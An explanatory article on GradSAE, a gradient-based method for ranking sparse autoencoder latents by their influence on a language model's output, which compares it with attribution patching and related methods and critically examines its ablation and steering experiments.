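# GradSAE: ranking sparse autoencoder latents by their influence on a model's output

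## What problem does GradSAE address?

GradSAE (Gradient Sparse Autoencoder) is a method for finding which latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) contributed most to a given output of a language model. An SAE is a separate network that researchers train to break a language model's internal vectors down into simpler parts, called latents. Researchers usually choose latents by how strongly they respond to the input text, but a latent can respond strongly and still make little difference to what the model writes. *Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) proposed GradSAE to address this problem by ranking latents by an estimate of how much they affect the output.

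### Sparse autoencoders and their latents

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. Each layer in turn rewrites these vectors, and the last layer turns them into a score for every token that might come next. The vectors must contain whatever the model has registered about the text, but their individual numbers are hard to interpret. For example, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a single neuron (one entry of such a vector) in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

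One possible explanation is superposition. On this hypothesis a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction, meaning its own combination of neurons. The crowding does little harm because only a few concepts are present in any one stretch of text. If that is right, a full list of the directions has to be longer than the vector itself, and an SAE is an attempt to learn such a list. Its encoder turns the vector x into a much longer list of numbers f, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from f:

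f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here E is a learned matrix, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each of the m entries of f is one latent's activation, which measures how strongly the latent fires at that token. Each latent has a fixed decoder direction dᵢ, and the rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of these directions weighted by the activations. The difference between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. Shu and colleagues omit the offsets and describe the rebuilding as lossless, which is an idealisation; Bricken and colleagues write it as an approximation.

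The lists can be very long. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and studied one with 4,096 in detail. Shu and colleagues' main experiments use an SAE with about 131,000 latents, of which roughly 103 are active on an average input. When there are more directions than entries in the vector x, there are infinitely many ways to write x as a sum of directions, and sparsity narrows them down. In the basic design, training penalises the SAE for reconstruction error and for the total size of its activations, so that it learns to use few latents at a time.

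That training objective doesn't depend on what the language model later does with the vector. Bricken and colleagues point this out and consider it an advantage, because it let them use downstream effects later to check the latents they had found. But it also means that an SAE can learn a latent that helps reconstruct the vector, whether or not the model's later layers use that latent.

### How a latent gets its label

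Training produces numbered latents without names. To name one, researchers usually run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages on which the latent fires most strongly, and look for what they have in common. They often use a larger language model for this last step. The procedure grew out of earlier work on single neurons in GPT-2, which *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes. In that work, GPT-4 was given passages on which a neuron was active and wrote a short explanation of the neuron. It then used only the explanation to predict the neuron's activations on given text, and the explanation scored well if the predictions correlated with the true values. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2024) used a similar approach for SAE latents in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet.

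Both the explaining and the scoring in this procedure concern the input. An explanation could predict a latent's activations perfectly without showing how the latent affects the text that the model produces. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that labels from current pipelines failed to capture how changing latents inside models affected the output. Descriptions based on the output, for instance on the tokens that gain weight when one stimulates the latent, matched these effects better. Combining the two kinds of description did best on tests of both input and output, so the usual labels do carry information, but only about the input.

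### Ablation and steering

To learn what a latent does to the output, one has to intervene on it. Ablation is the simplest way: set the latent's activation to zero, rebuild the vector, and let the remaining layers run. The rebuilt vector loses the term fᵢdᵢ and is otherwise the same, so any change in the model's output at the end comes from that latent. (A variant, mean ablation, sets the activation to its average instead of zero.)

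Steering uses the same sparse autoencoder to control the model. A researcher raises or lowers the activations of chosen latents, or adds a multiple of a latent's decoder direction directly to the model's internal vector, to move the output towards a desired result. To make a model refuse fewer requests, for example, they might look for a latent whose most strongly activating passages are all refusals, and lower its activation. They choose the latent by its label, which is based on its activations.

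An invented example shows how choosing latents by activation can go wrong. A model reads that a lighthouse opened in 1871 and that storms have damaged it twice since. Asked when the lighthouse opened, the model answers "1871". One latent fires on words for bad weather and reaches an activation of 12 at "storms". Another fires on opening dates and reaches only 2. Setting the weather latent to zero lowers the score of the answer "1871" from 9.0 to 8.9, while setting the date latent to zero lowers it from 9.0 to 5. Someone choosing by activation would pick the weather latent, even though changing it hardly affects the answer. Its label is correct, since it does detect weather words, but the later layers made little use of it in answering this question.

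If the question changes to "What damaged the lighthouse?", the weather latent may well become the important one. But a typical language model processes text from left to right, so if the passage comes before the question, changing the question doesn't change any of the activations on the passage. A ranking based on those activations would therefore be the same for both questions. Information about which latents matter has to come from the output.

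Some evidence that size is a poor guide to effect came before GradSAE. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) pushed the internal vectors of language models in random directions and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. The length of the push correlated only weakly with the change, and the effect of a push could vary by up to three orders of magnitude depending on its direction. Estimates based on the gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the vector changes slightly, were generally better, especially for small pushes and in later layers. However, the model may respond differently to the directions an SAE has learned than to random ones. Olmo and colleagues also present evidence that outputs are more sensitive to changes along the differences between real internal vectors than along random directions. Their result makes it plausible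 that ranking latents by activation is misleading, but it doesn't measure how misleading.

### The two hypotheses

Shu and colleagues base their paper on the hypotheses that active latents do not contribute equally to the model's output, and that only latents with high causal influence are effective for steering.

A hundred active latents almost certainly don't all contribute equally to a model's output, since exact equality would be a strange coincidence. The important questions are how unequal the contributions are and whether ranking latents by activation already finds the largest contributors. If it did, GradSAE would be unnecessary. GradSAE multiplies each latent's activation by a gradient to estimate the effect of ablating that latent. The paper's experiments compare the two rankings and find that ablating the latents GradSAE ranks highest damages the model's answers more than ablating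 those with the highest activations.

The second hypothesis is much stronger because of the word "only", and its meaning depends on which input is used to measure influence. Shu and colleagues define a latent's influence as the difference between the output with its activation in place and the output with that activation set to zero. A latent that is inactive on a prompt therefore has zero influence there. Yet steering often involves activating a latent that was inactive, and Olmo and colleagues found that adding decoder directions in arbitrary contexts does, on average, raise the probability of the tokens associated with them. If the hypothesis meant influence on the same prompt that is being steered, it would be false.

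GradSAE's steering experiment takes latents that were influential when the model answered one question and injects them while it answers a different question about the same passage. This suggests a more reasonable reading of the claim, that a latent's influence on a prompt where the model gives the desired answer predicts its usefulness on a prompt where the model does not. This transfer between prompts could fail even if GradSAE measured influence perfectly on each.

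Shu and colleagues also write that existing approaches assume that a latent's activation reflects a causal influence on the output, and that nobody has ever proved this. They cite Templeton and colleagues among those who interpret or steer with activations alone, and they point to recent reports of steering with unintended effects. Their criticism fits the usual labelling procedure better than the field as a whole, which seems to have neglected effects on the output more in everyday practice than in principle. Bricken and colleagues had already required that a good decomposition let one interpret both when a latent fires and what it does downstream, and that the two interpretations agree. They also published their latents' effects on the output tokens alongside the activating examples. Olmo and colleagues cite Templeton and colleagues as earlier evidence that gradients give accurate local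 estimates of how the output changes, which suggests that Templeton and colleagues did not look only at activations.

### Publication

The preprint lists five authors: Dong Shu of Northwestern University; Xuansheng Wu and Ninghao Liu of the University of Georgia; and Haiyan Zhao and Mengnan Du of the New Jersey Institute of Technology. They posted it on arXiv on 12 May 2025. The paper appeared in the main proceedings of EMNLP, a leading conference on natural language processing, held in Suzhou, China, in November 2025.

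Versions of the abstract differ on whether to call the latents' influence on the output "causal". The arXiv version uses "causal influence", while the version in the ACL Anthology, the online archive of the conference proceedings, omits "causal" in both places. This is weak evidence that Shu and colleagues changed their minds, because the Hong Kong Polytechnic University's record of the same conference paper still has "causal influence". That record also replaces the preprint's anonymous code link with a named public one, so its text is probably not just a copy of the preprint's abstract. A change of mind would be of some interest because the GradSAE score estimates the result of an intervention without carrying it out.

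### GradSAE and g-SAE

Despite its name, GradSAE is a method for scoring the latents of an already trained SAE, not a new kind of autoencoder. Shu and colleagues call it "training-free" because it leaves the SAE's weights unchanged. For their main experiments, they used an SAE from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models. Their appendix confusingly lists GradSAE under "architectural improvements" to SAEs, alongside designs that do change how an SAE computes its activations.

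The similarly named g-SAE, or Gradient SAE, is such a design. Olmo and colleagues, at Brigham Young University, released it in November 2024, half a year before GradSAE, and Olmo and colleagues published it in the Findings of NAACL, another language-processing conference, in April 2025. It uses gradients while the SAE is still learning. The starting point is a TopK SAE, which at each token keeps the k latents with the largest values and sets the rest to zero. A g-SAE chooses the k latents by a different quantity:

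zᵢ + β · zᵢ · |dᵢ · ∇L(x)|

Here zᵢ is the latent's value before selection, ∇L(x) is the gradient of the language model's prediction error with respect to the vector x, and β sets how much weight the gradient gets. The second term approximates how much the error would change if the latent were off. Selected latents keep their ordinary values, and the SAE is still trained to reduce reconstruction error. But only the selected latents are updated, so the SAE gradually shifts towards directions that the model's output is sensitive to.

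The two methods address the same problem at different stages, g-SAEs during training and GradSAE afterwards. Olmo and colleagues worry that ordinary training neglects directions with small activations and large effects, so an SAE may never learn good latents for them. Ranking the latents of an existing SAE, as GradSAE does, cannot supply the missing ones. But a g-SAE has to be trained from scratch for each model and layer, which took two to three hours on machines such as one with eight A100 processors even for the small model GPT-2. A user who wants to explain one particular answer also still has to decide which of the g-SAE's active latents to look at. GradSAE's score could be applied to a g-SAE. The GradSAE preprint, by Shu and colleagues, does not cite the earlier method.

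## How does GradSAE score a latent, and how does that differ from attribution patching?

GradSAE scores a latent by multiplying its activation by its gradient, which estimates how ablating the latent would change the model's answer. Researchers had already used this product, including on SAE latents, under the name attribution patching, so much of what they learned about its errors also applies to GradSAE.

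### From ablation to a gradient

Shu and colleagues define influence by ablation at a single token. If S is the model's output score for the answer it gave, and fₙᵢ is the activation of latent i at token n, then:

influence = S(with fₙᵢ) − S(with fₙᵢ = 0)

A positive value means the latent supported the answer. The paper writes S as a probability but describes it as a logit, the raw number a model assigns to a token before converting these numbers into probabilities. The two can give different results. For example, a latent that raised every token's logit equally would have a positive influence on the answer's logit but none on its probability.

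Measuring influence exactly takes a separate forward pass (a run of the model from input to output) for each latent at each token. If a prompt has 150 tokens and 100 latents are active at each, that makes 15,000 runs. GradSAE replaces them with an estimate:

influence ≈ fₙᵢ × ∂S/∂fₙᵢ

Multiplying the gradient ∂S/∂fₙᵢ by fₙᵢ applies the local rate of change over the whole distance from fₙᵢ to zero. Backpropagation, the algorithm used to compute gradients in training, finds the gradients of S for all latents at all tokens in a single backward pass. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so a forward and a backward pass together take the computation of about three runs, instead of 15,000.

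One pass is enough because a latent affects the later layers only through its term fₙᵢdᵢ in the rebuilt vector. The gradient of S with respect to the latent's activation fₙᵢ is therefore the dot product of its decoder direction dᵢ with the gradient of S with respect to that vector. A latent scores highly if it is active and the answer is sensitive to changes along its decoder direction.

Suppose one latent has an activation of 8 and a gradient of 0.01, and another has an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 1.2. Their GradSAE scores are 0.08 and 0.60, so GradSAE puts the second latent ahead by a factor of 7.5. Ranking by activation would put the first ahead by a factor of 16.

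GradSAE then averages each latent's scores over all the input tokens to get its influence score, and discards every latent whose influence score is not positive. Averaging makes the scores small. For example, a latent that scores 0.60 at one of 150 tokens and zero at the rest gets an influence score of 0.004. But GradSAE divides every latent's total by the same number, so on a single prompt it ranks latents exactly as a sum would. Averaging also lets opposite effects cancel, so a latent that helps the answer at one token and hurts it equally at another is discarded.

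### The Taylor derivation

In an appendix, Shu and colleagues offer a proof that the gradient formula approximates ablation. It uses a first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve near some point with the straight line that has the curve's slope there. They expand around the ablated point, where the activation is zero. For a single activation f, with everything else fixed, this gives:

S(f) ≈ S(0) + S′(0) × f

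The next line of the derivation omits the mark that shows where to take the slope, and the final formula doesn't specify it either. The fast method has to use S′(f), the slope at the latent's actual activation, because finding S′(0), the slope at the ablated point, would require running the model with that latent ablated, which would already give the exact effect.

That version can be derived just as briefly by expanding around f instead, which gives S(0) ≈ S(f) − S′(f) × f and rearranges into a formula of the same form. The slip is easy to fix, but the slopes S′(0) and S′(f) can be very different.

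GradSAE can miss an important latent almost completely when the output curve is nearly flat at the latent's current activation. Suppose the output is sigmoid(2h), where h is the latent's activation and the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and flattens at both ends. Ablating the latent takes h from 4 to 0 and lowers the output from almost exactly 1 to 0.5, so the true effect is about 0.50. The gradient at h = 4 predicts an effect of about 0.003. The gradient at h = 0, where the curve is steepest, predicts 2.0, which is impossible for an output between 0 and 1.

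In general, the error equals half the squared activation times the curvature of S at some point between zero and f. The appendix assumes only that the model's output is continuous, which doesn't limit the curvature. So the derivation supports the formula for weakly active latents, or where the model responds almost linearly, but the formula's accuracy for strongly active latents has to be measured.

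### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, the older method, began as a shortcut for activation patching, in which researchers compare two prompts that differ in one detail. For example, a model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". If the second "John" becomes "Mary", the right completion is "John". To find where the model represents this difference, researchers copy a single internal value from the run on the first prompt into the run on the second, and measure how far the output moves from "John" towards "Mary". Each value they test requires a separate forward pass.

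Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed estimating all of these effects together:

effect ≈ (value on the other prompt − value on this prompt) × gradient on this prompt

Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many values one tests. Nanda estimates that actually patching every attention head (a unit that moves information between tokens) at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL would take about 30,000 times as much compute. Nanda meant attribution patching to find candidates that slower methods would then check.

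If there is no second prompt, zero can replace the other prompt's value. The formula then becomes −f × gradient, which is GradSAE's score for a latent at a token with the sign reversed. Marks, Rager and colleagues published this version for SAE latents in *Sparse Feature Circuits* in March 2024, fourteen months before GradSAE. The sign differs only because they subtract the original output from the ablated one, while Shu and colleagues subtract the ablated output from the original. The GradSAE preprint cites neither Nanda's post nor *Sparse Feature Circuits*.

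Zero is a more natural baseline for a latent than for a neuron, since most latents are inactive at most tokens. But in the John and Mary example, latents that detect English text, or that indicate the next word should be a name, are about equally active on both prompts, so their scores are near zero when the second prompt is the baseline. With a zero baseline, their scores reflect their full activation. A GradSAE ranking can therefore mix the latents behind a particular answer with latents that support any answer of that kind.

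Marks and colleagues used their scores to build circuits, small networks of latents that account for a behaviour. In Pythia-70M, a small language model, fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of its ability to match verbs to their subjects, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half.

Marks and colleagues used the zero baseline in a second experiment. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that it could succeed by detecting gender. Their method picked out 67 latents behind the classifier's decisions. They inspected these, judged 55 irrelevant to profession and ablated those. On a balanced set of biographies, accuracy on profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%, while the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0%, close to chance. This is good evidence that effect-based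 scores can find latents worth changing, although people decided which of them to remove. The experiment also doesn't quite test GradSAE's score, because Marks and colleagues used integrated gradients, a more accurate estimate.

### What GradSAE changes

The averaging over tokens is a smaller difference than it looks. Marks and colleagues sum a latent's effects over tokens when their texts have no common template, and on one prompt a sum and an average give the same ranking. (For sentences built on a template, they keep the positions separate, which avoids cancellation between tokens.)

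Keeping only positive scores has more effect on the result. Marks and colleagues keep latents whose estimated effect is large in either direction, so their circuits include latents that push the model towards the wrong answer. GradSAE discards these, and its bottom set consists of the latents with the smallest positive scores, which are nearly irrelevant. Discarding latents with negative scores may be acceptable for explaining why a model gave an answer, but it could be a real loss for steering, where suppressing a latent that works against the desired output is an obvious thing to try.

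GradSAE scores the latents of one layer at a time. Marks and colleagues trained SAEs on the outputs of every layer and on the two main components within each layer, and also estimated the strength of the connections between latents. GradSAE is simpler and needs only one SAE, but it can't show how a latent's influence reaches the output.

The remaining difference is the reconstruction error. Shu and colleagues treat the reconstruction as lossless and pass the rebuilt vector x̂ to the later layers in place of the original x. But real SAEs are lossy, and in Marks and colleagues' SAEs the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in the vectors. Templeton and colleagues report only that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so the error could be as much as 35%.

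The lost part matters to the model's performance, which collapsed when Marks and colleagues left out the errors of the SAEs on the residual stream (the main vector that each layer reads and adds to). Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) found the same with the same SAEs in *RelP*. GradSAE's main experiments also use a residual-stream SAE, but a different one on a much larger model, so the size of the damage may differ.

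Without the error term, GradSAE measures influence in a slightly altered model, and its latent scores leave out whatever the error contributed to the original answer. Marks and colleagues add the error back after decoding and treat it as a constant when they compute the latents' gradients. The later layers then receive exactly the vector they would have received without the SAE. The error also gets its own score, which measures how much of the behaviour the latents fail to explain.

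### Known failures and remedies

Marks and colleagues compared estimated and exact effects for SAE latents and SAE errors on 30 inputs. The gradient method's estimates were generally good, but they were too low in the early residual stream and in the first layer's MLP (the component that processes each token's vector separately). Nanda had found similar weak spots when patching whole components of GPT-2 Small, and suggested that a linear approximation works better for small changes than for replacing an entire residual-stream vector. Ablating one latent is a much smaller change, which may be why the method works better on latents.

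In their main setting for GradSAE, Shu and colleagues use layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, the earliest of the three layers they tried. It is hard to tell whether this counts as early when compared with Pythia-70M, which has only six layers.

Integrated gradients correct much of the underestimation. The method averages the gradients at several evenly spaced points between zero and the latent's actual activation, rather than using only the gradient at that activation. In the sigmoid example, ten points starting from zero give an estimate of 0.60, compared with 0.003 from the single gradient and a true effect of 0.50. The extra computation depends on the number of points and on how many layers of latents feed into one another. GradSAE works on one layer, where no latent depends on another, so ten points would take about ten times as long, which is still far less time than thousands of ablations would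 take.

In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) investigated why attribution patching sometimes gives important components low scores (false negatives). They studied neurons and parts of attention heads rather than SAE latents. One cause is saturation. An attention head compares a "query" from one token with "keys" from others to decide how much weight to give each token. If only one key varies, the weight follows a sigmoid curve, so the example above is realistic. To address this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. This works for a single query or key, but a latent in the residual stream can affect the queries and keys of many heads at once, so applying it to GradSAE would take more work.

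The other cause is cancellation between a latent's direct and indirect effects. Suppose a latent raises the answer's score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through a later layer, so its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate drops to 0.01. Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the results. This makes an accidental near-zero estimate less likely, but it also removes the sign, which GradSAE needs in order to discard latents that lower the answer's score.

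Kramár and colleagues also recommend a check that GradSAE could adopt unchanged, which is to carry out the real intervention on the top candidates in ranked order. For the top 50 latents on one prompt, this would take only 50 extra runs. This check finds latents that score too high but not ones that score too low, so Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the low-scoring components to estimate how much they have missed.

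None of this helps with redundancy. If either of two latents is enough to produce the answer, ablating just one changes nothing, as Nanda points out for components in general. Even an exact calculation of influence, as Shu and colleagues define it, would therefore give zero for both.

RelP (relevance patching) is a newer remedy that still needs only one backward pass. During that pass, it treats certain parts of the model as constants, which makes the model closer to linear. For example, a common unit called SiLU outputs x × sigmoid(x). It outputs 1.76 at x = 2 and 0 at x = 0, so changing x from 2 to 0 lowers the output by 1.76. The ordinary gradient at x = 2 predicts a drop of 2.18. RelP holds the sigmoid factor at 0.88 and gets 2 × 0.88 = 1.76, which is exactly right in this simple case. Similar rules hold constant the attention weights and the factor by which the model rescales its vectors.

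Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on sentences like the one about John and Mary. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, estimates from ordinary attribution patching had a correlation of 0.006 with the results of real patching, while RelP's had a correlation of 0.956. This test covered whole components rather than latents, so attribution patching may not do as badly on latents. On SAE circuits in Pythia-70M, RelP did about as well as integrated gradients with ten steps.

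*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) applies RelP to Llama 3.1 8B. One version uses a zero baseline and differs from GradSAE's score only in how it computes the gradient. RelP gave slightly better circuits than integrated gradients for SAEs on MLP outputs, but no improvement for SAEs on the residual stream, the kind GradSAE uses. RelP could still be better than GradSAE's plain gradient, which was not included in that comparison. But because RelP holds the attention weights fixed, it gives no credit to a latent that affects the answer only by changing which tokens the model attends to.

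### Did earlier work rely on activations alone?

The 2024 version of *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which Anthropic published on the Transformer Circuits Thread, has a section on finding latents by their effect on the output, although Shu and colleagues count the report among the works that rely on activations alone. It defines a latent's attribution as its activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the gradient, and identifies this as attribution patching with a baseline of zero. This is GradSAE's formula for a latent at one token, except for the choice of output score. *Scaling Monosemanticity* uses the difference between the logits of two possible next tokens, which cancels out anything that raises both equally.

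The report also compares ranking latents by activation with ranking them by attribution. In one example, Claude 3 Sonnet has to name the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents whose ablation most reduced the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" concerned Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers. By activation, the Lakers latent ranked 70th, the California latent 97th and the Los Angeles latent 162nd. Eight of the ten latents with the highest attributions were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with three of the ten most active latents. When the question was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect.

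Across this prompt and one other, attribution correlated with the effect of ablation at about 0.81, and activation at 0.12. Two prompts is a very small sample, and the researchers call the Bryant example somewhat cherry-picked. But they made GradSAE's central comparison a year before GradSAE, got the same result, and checked it against individual ablations.

The criticism is wrong about how *Scaling Monosemanticity* interprets latents, but partly right about steering. The researchers used attribution to find latents behind the model's refusals of harmful requests, but they mainly searched for latents of interest by writing a prompt on the topic and looking at which ones fired most strongly.

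## What did the authors' experiments find?

Shu and colleagues tested GradSAE by ablating latents and by steering with them. Ablating the latents that GradSAE ranks highest reduced the number of correct answers much more than ablating the most active ones. Steering also worked better with GradSAE's latents, but even in the best setting it produced the desired answer only about 8% of the time.

### The questions, the model and the scores

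Both tests use SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. Crowdworkers wrote more than 100,000 questions for it, based on Wikipedia paragraphs, and each answer is a stretch of text from the paragraph (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). For example, a paragraph about precipitation comes with the questions "What causes precipitation to fall?" (answer: "gravity") and "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?" (answer: "within a cloud"). Shu and colleagues used the validation set, where passages average 124 words and have about five questions each, and answers average three words.

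They report two scores. Exact match is the percentage of questions on which the model's answer is identical to a reference answer, ignoring capitals, punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision P, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer, with recall R, the share of the reference answer's words that the model gave:

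F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A good answer can score zero on exact match. If the model answers "in a cloud" instead of "within a cloud", exact match is zero, and F1 is 50% because precision and recall are both one half.

The model is Gemma 2 9B Instruct, which has 42 layers. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) lists SAEs for this model only at layers 9, 20 and 31. Shu and colleagues used the 131,000-latent version at each of these layers, though they ran most of their experiments at layer 9.

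Shu and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly when it always chose the most probable next token. Exact match therefore starts at 100%, and any drop comes from the intervention. They don't say whether the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original vector during this filtering, but it probably did. The SAE's errors can harm the model's predictions, so the replacement alone would probably change some answers. Yet every answer stayed correct when they zeroed a single bottom-ranked latent. If the filtering used the reconstruction, the sample excludes any question that the model would get wrong because of the SAE's errors alone.

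### The ablation test

For each question, Shu and colleagues ranked the latents, set the top K to zero at every token of the prompt, and had the model answer again using the rebuilt vector. They repeated this with the K latents that had the lowest positive scores. They ran both tests again using activation ranking, which orders latents by their mean activation over the prompt and ignores the gradient.

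K was 1, 10, 20, 30 or "50%", which means half the number of latents active at the prompt's last token, or about 51 on average. The name "50%" is misleading because each token activates its own set of latents. A whole prompt probably activates far more than the roughly 103 active at one token, so 51 is probably much less than half of the total.

These are the scores at layer 9 after ablating the top set, in percent:

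| K | Activation ranking, exact match | GradSAE, exact match | Activation ranking, F1 | GradSAE, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.79 | 80.45 | 97.04 | 82.67 |
| 10 | 91.81 | 51.21 | 94.46 | 60.46 |
| 20 | 85.47 | 39.48 | 88.49 | 50.51 |
| 30 | 75.42 | 37.80 | 79.62 | 49.37 |
| 50% (about 51) | 53.42 | 30.58 | 58.46 | 43.33 |

Ablating the single latent that GradSAE ranks highest breaks almost four times as many answers as ablating the most active latent. Ablating GradSAE's top 10 does slightly more damage than ablating the 51 most active latents. The gap in exact match between the two rankings is widest at K=20, at 46 percentage points, and narrows to 23 points at K=50%, probably because the longer list of active latents includes more of the ones that influence the output. Ablating the bottom-ranked latents leaves exact match above 98% and F1 above 99% under either ranking.

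Shu and colleagues give no error bars and don't state how many questions they used, but their scores suggest about 537. All ten distinct exact-match values below 100% for K from 1% to 30%, including those for the bottom sets, are whole multiples of 1/537. The values for K=50% don't fit this pattern and may come from a different sample. With 537 questions, the 95% margin of error on each top-set score is between two and just over four percentage points. The gaps between the methods are much larger, so the missing error bars matter little for this result.

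The two rankings also pick mostly different latents. At K=50%, only 18.06% of the latents in activation ranking's top set are also in GradSAE's. Shu and colleagues take this as a sign that activation alone doesn't reliably indicate influence. But 18% is probably well above chance. If 2,000 latents were active somewhere in a prompt, two random sets of 51 would share about 2.6% of their members. Activation seems to carry some information about influence, which makes sense because it is one of the two factors in GradSAE's score.

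### Other layers and another model

GradSAE's advantage in the ablation test is larger at later layers. With K=50%, ablating the latents GradSAE ranks highest leaves exact match at 9.06% at layer 20 and 6.53% at layer 31, compared with 73.83% and 69.52% when the latents are ranked by activation.

Shu and colleagues describe GradSAE as robust to the choice of layer, because the difference between its top and bottom sets persists at all three layers. The difference grows from 68 points at layer 9 to 88 at layer 20 and 90 at layer 31. One possible reason is that the gradient passes through fewer layers, so the linear approximation is more accurate. Another is that latents near the end of the model represent the words of the answer. Removing those would prevent the model from giving the answer without revealing much about how it found it. F1 at layer 20 is 38.35%, far above exact match, so many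 of the damaged answers there keep some of the right words. At layer 31, F1 falls to 17.38%.

For activation ranking, the authors report that the difference between the top and bottom sets shrinks in deeper layers. It falls from 45 points at layer 9 to 22 at layer 20 but rises to 27 at layer 31, and three layers are too few to establish a trend.

They repeated the ablation test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, using an SAE with 65,536 latents at layer 25. About 52 latents are active per token there, so K=50% means about 26. Exact match fell to 65.71% when they ablated GradSAE's top latent and to 88.57% when they ablated the most active one. At K=10 the scores were 58.14% with GradSAE's ranking and 80.02% with ranking by activation, and at K=50% they were 48.57% and 65.71%. Ablating the bottom sets again had almost no effect.

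The Llama sample may have been very small. Four of the six distinct exact-match values below 100% are multiples of 1/35, which would be a surprising coincidence with a large sample. This is only an inference, since the other two values don't fit and a multiple of 35, such as 70, would fit the four equally well. With 35 questions, the scores at K=50% would be 17 and 23 correct answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The Llama result is in the same direction as the Gemma results but adds little evidence.

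Shu and colleagues state two limitations. They studied only question answering, and they studied only instruction-tuned models, because in practice only these could answer the questions. They leave other tasks and models to future work. They don't discuss the design of their comparisons.

### How demanding was the ablation test?

This test favors GradSAE. Its ranking uses the gradient of the model's answer, and the test measures how often the model stops giving that same answer on the same prompt. Activation ranking uses no information about the answer, so it is unsurprising that GradSAE did better.

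GradSAE could still have failed, since saturation or cancellation can make a gradient a poor guide to the effect of ablation. And using an answer to choose latents is legitimate if the aim is to explain that answer. The result shows that the approximation is good enough to be useful for this purpose, even when many latents, each scored separately, are ablated together. But it doesn't show that the chosen latents matter on any other prompt. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) address this in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* by choosing latents on one set of prompts and testing them on another. They also keep the SAE's error term.

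Ablating GradSAE's latents does more damage, but probably not simply because it changes the model's vector more. Every decoder direction in Gemma Scope has length 1, so a latent's activation equals the length of the term that ablation removes. Ranking by activation therefore picks the latents with the largest terms on average, yet ablating them does less harm. This is the experiment's best evidence that the direction of a change matters as well as its size.

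Activation ranking is also a rather weak baseline. Averaging over the whole prompt favours latents that fire on many tokens, which may represent general properties of the text, such as its language or topic. Someone looking for the latents behind an answer could instead use activations on the question or the last token, or compare each latent's activation with its usual level. Shu and colleagues also didn't test choosing latents by their labels.

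They also left out three comparisons that would make the results easier to interpret:

- Ranking active latents by gradient alone would show whether multiplying by the activation helps.
- Ranking them by exact ablation would show how much damage the best possible single latent can do. GradSAE's top latent breaks about 20% of answers, but nobody can tell from these results whether another latent would have broken 25% or 60%. Finding out would be affordable for a few dozen questions.
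- Ablating random active latents would show how much damage to expect from an arbitrary choice. It would probably be small, since even the ten most active latents leave 92% of answers intact.

The bottom-ranked latents are a poor substitute for randomly chosen ones. Activation ranking's bottom set contains latents that barely fired, so setting them to zero changes almost nothing. GradSAE's bottom set contains latents whose estimated effect is close to zero. Setting these to zero did little harm, which confirms that the latents GradSAE scores lowest don't have large effects. But they come from the extreme end of a long list, and latents from the middle would have tested the scores better.

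The ablation results clearly support the hypothesis that active latents contribute unequally to the output. Even the top and bottom sets ranked by activation are enough to confirm this. The results also support the more interesting claim that ranking by activation misses many of the latents that matter most for an answer, at least for short answers taken from a passage.

### The steering test

The steering test needs two questions about the same passage, such as the two about precipitation. The aim is to make the model read "What causes precipitation to fall?" and reply "within a cloud", which is the answer to the other question. The procedure is as follows:

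1. Choose another question about the same passage at random and run the model on it.
2. Rank the latents on that run, and record the top K together with their values.
3. Run the model on the original question and set that question's own top K latents to zero at every token.
4. Put in the latents recorded from the other question, with their values, and let the model answer.

Shu and colleagues then score the reply against the other question's answer. Without steering, both exact match and F1 are zero. Shu and colleagues don't specify whether the value they insert is a latent's activation at each token or an average, which matters because the two questions usually differ in length.

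The scores for the top sets, in percent, were:

| K | Activation ranking, exact match | GradSAE, exact match | Activation ranking, F1 | GradSAE, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.18 | 4.58 | 5.77 | 6.43 |
| 10 | 4.59 | 7.99 | 6.69 | 10.21 |
| 20 | 2.19 | 4.78 | 3.32 | 6.63 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 3.59 | 1.62 | 4.88 |
| 50% (about 51) | 0.20 | 3.39 | 0.55 | 4.58 |

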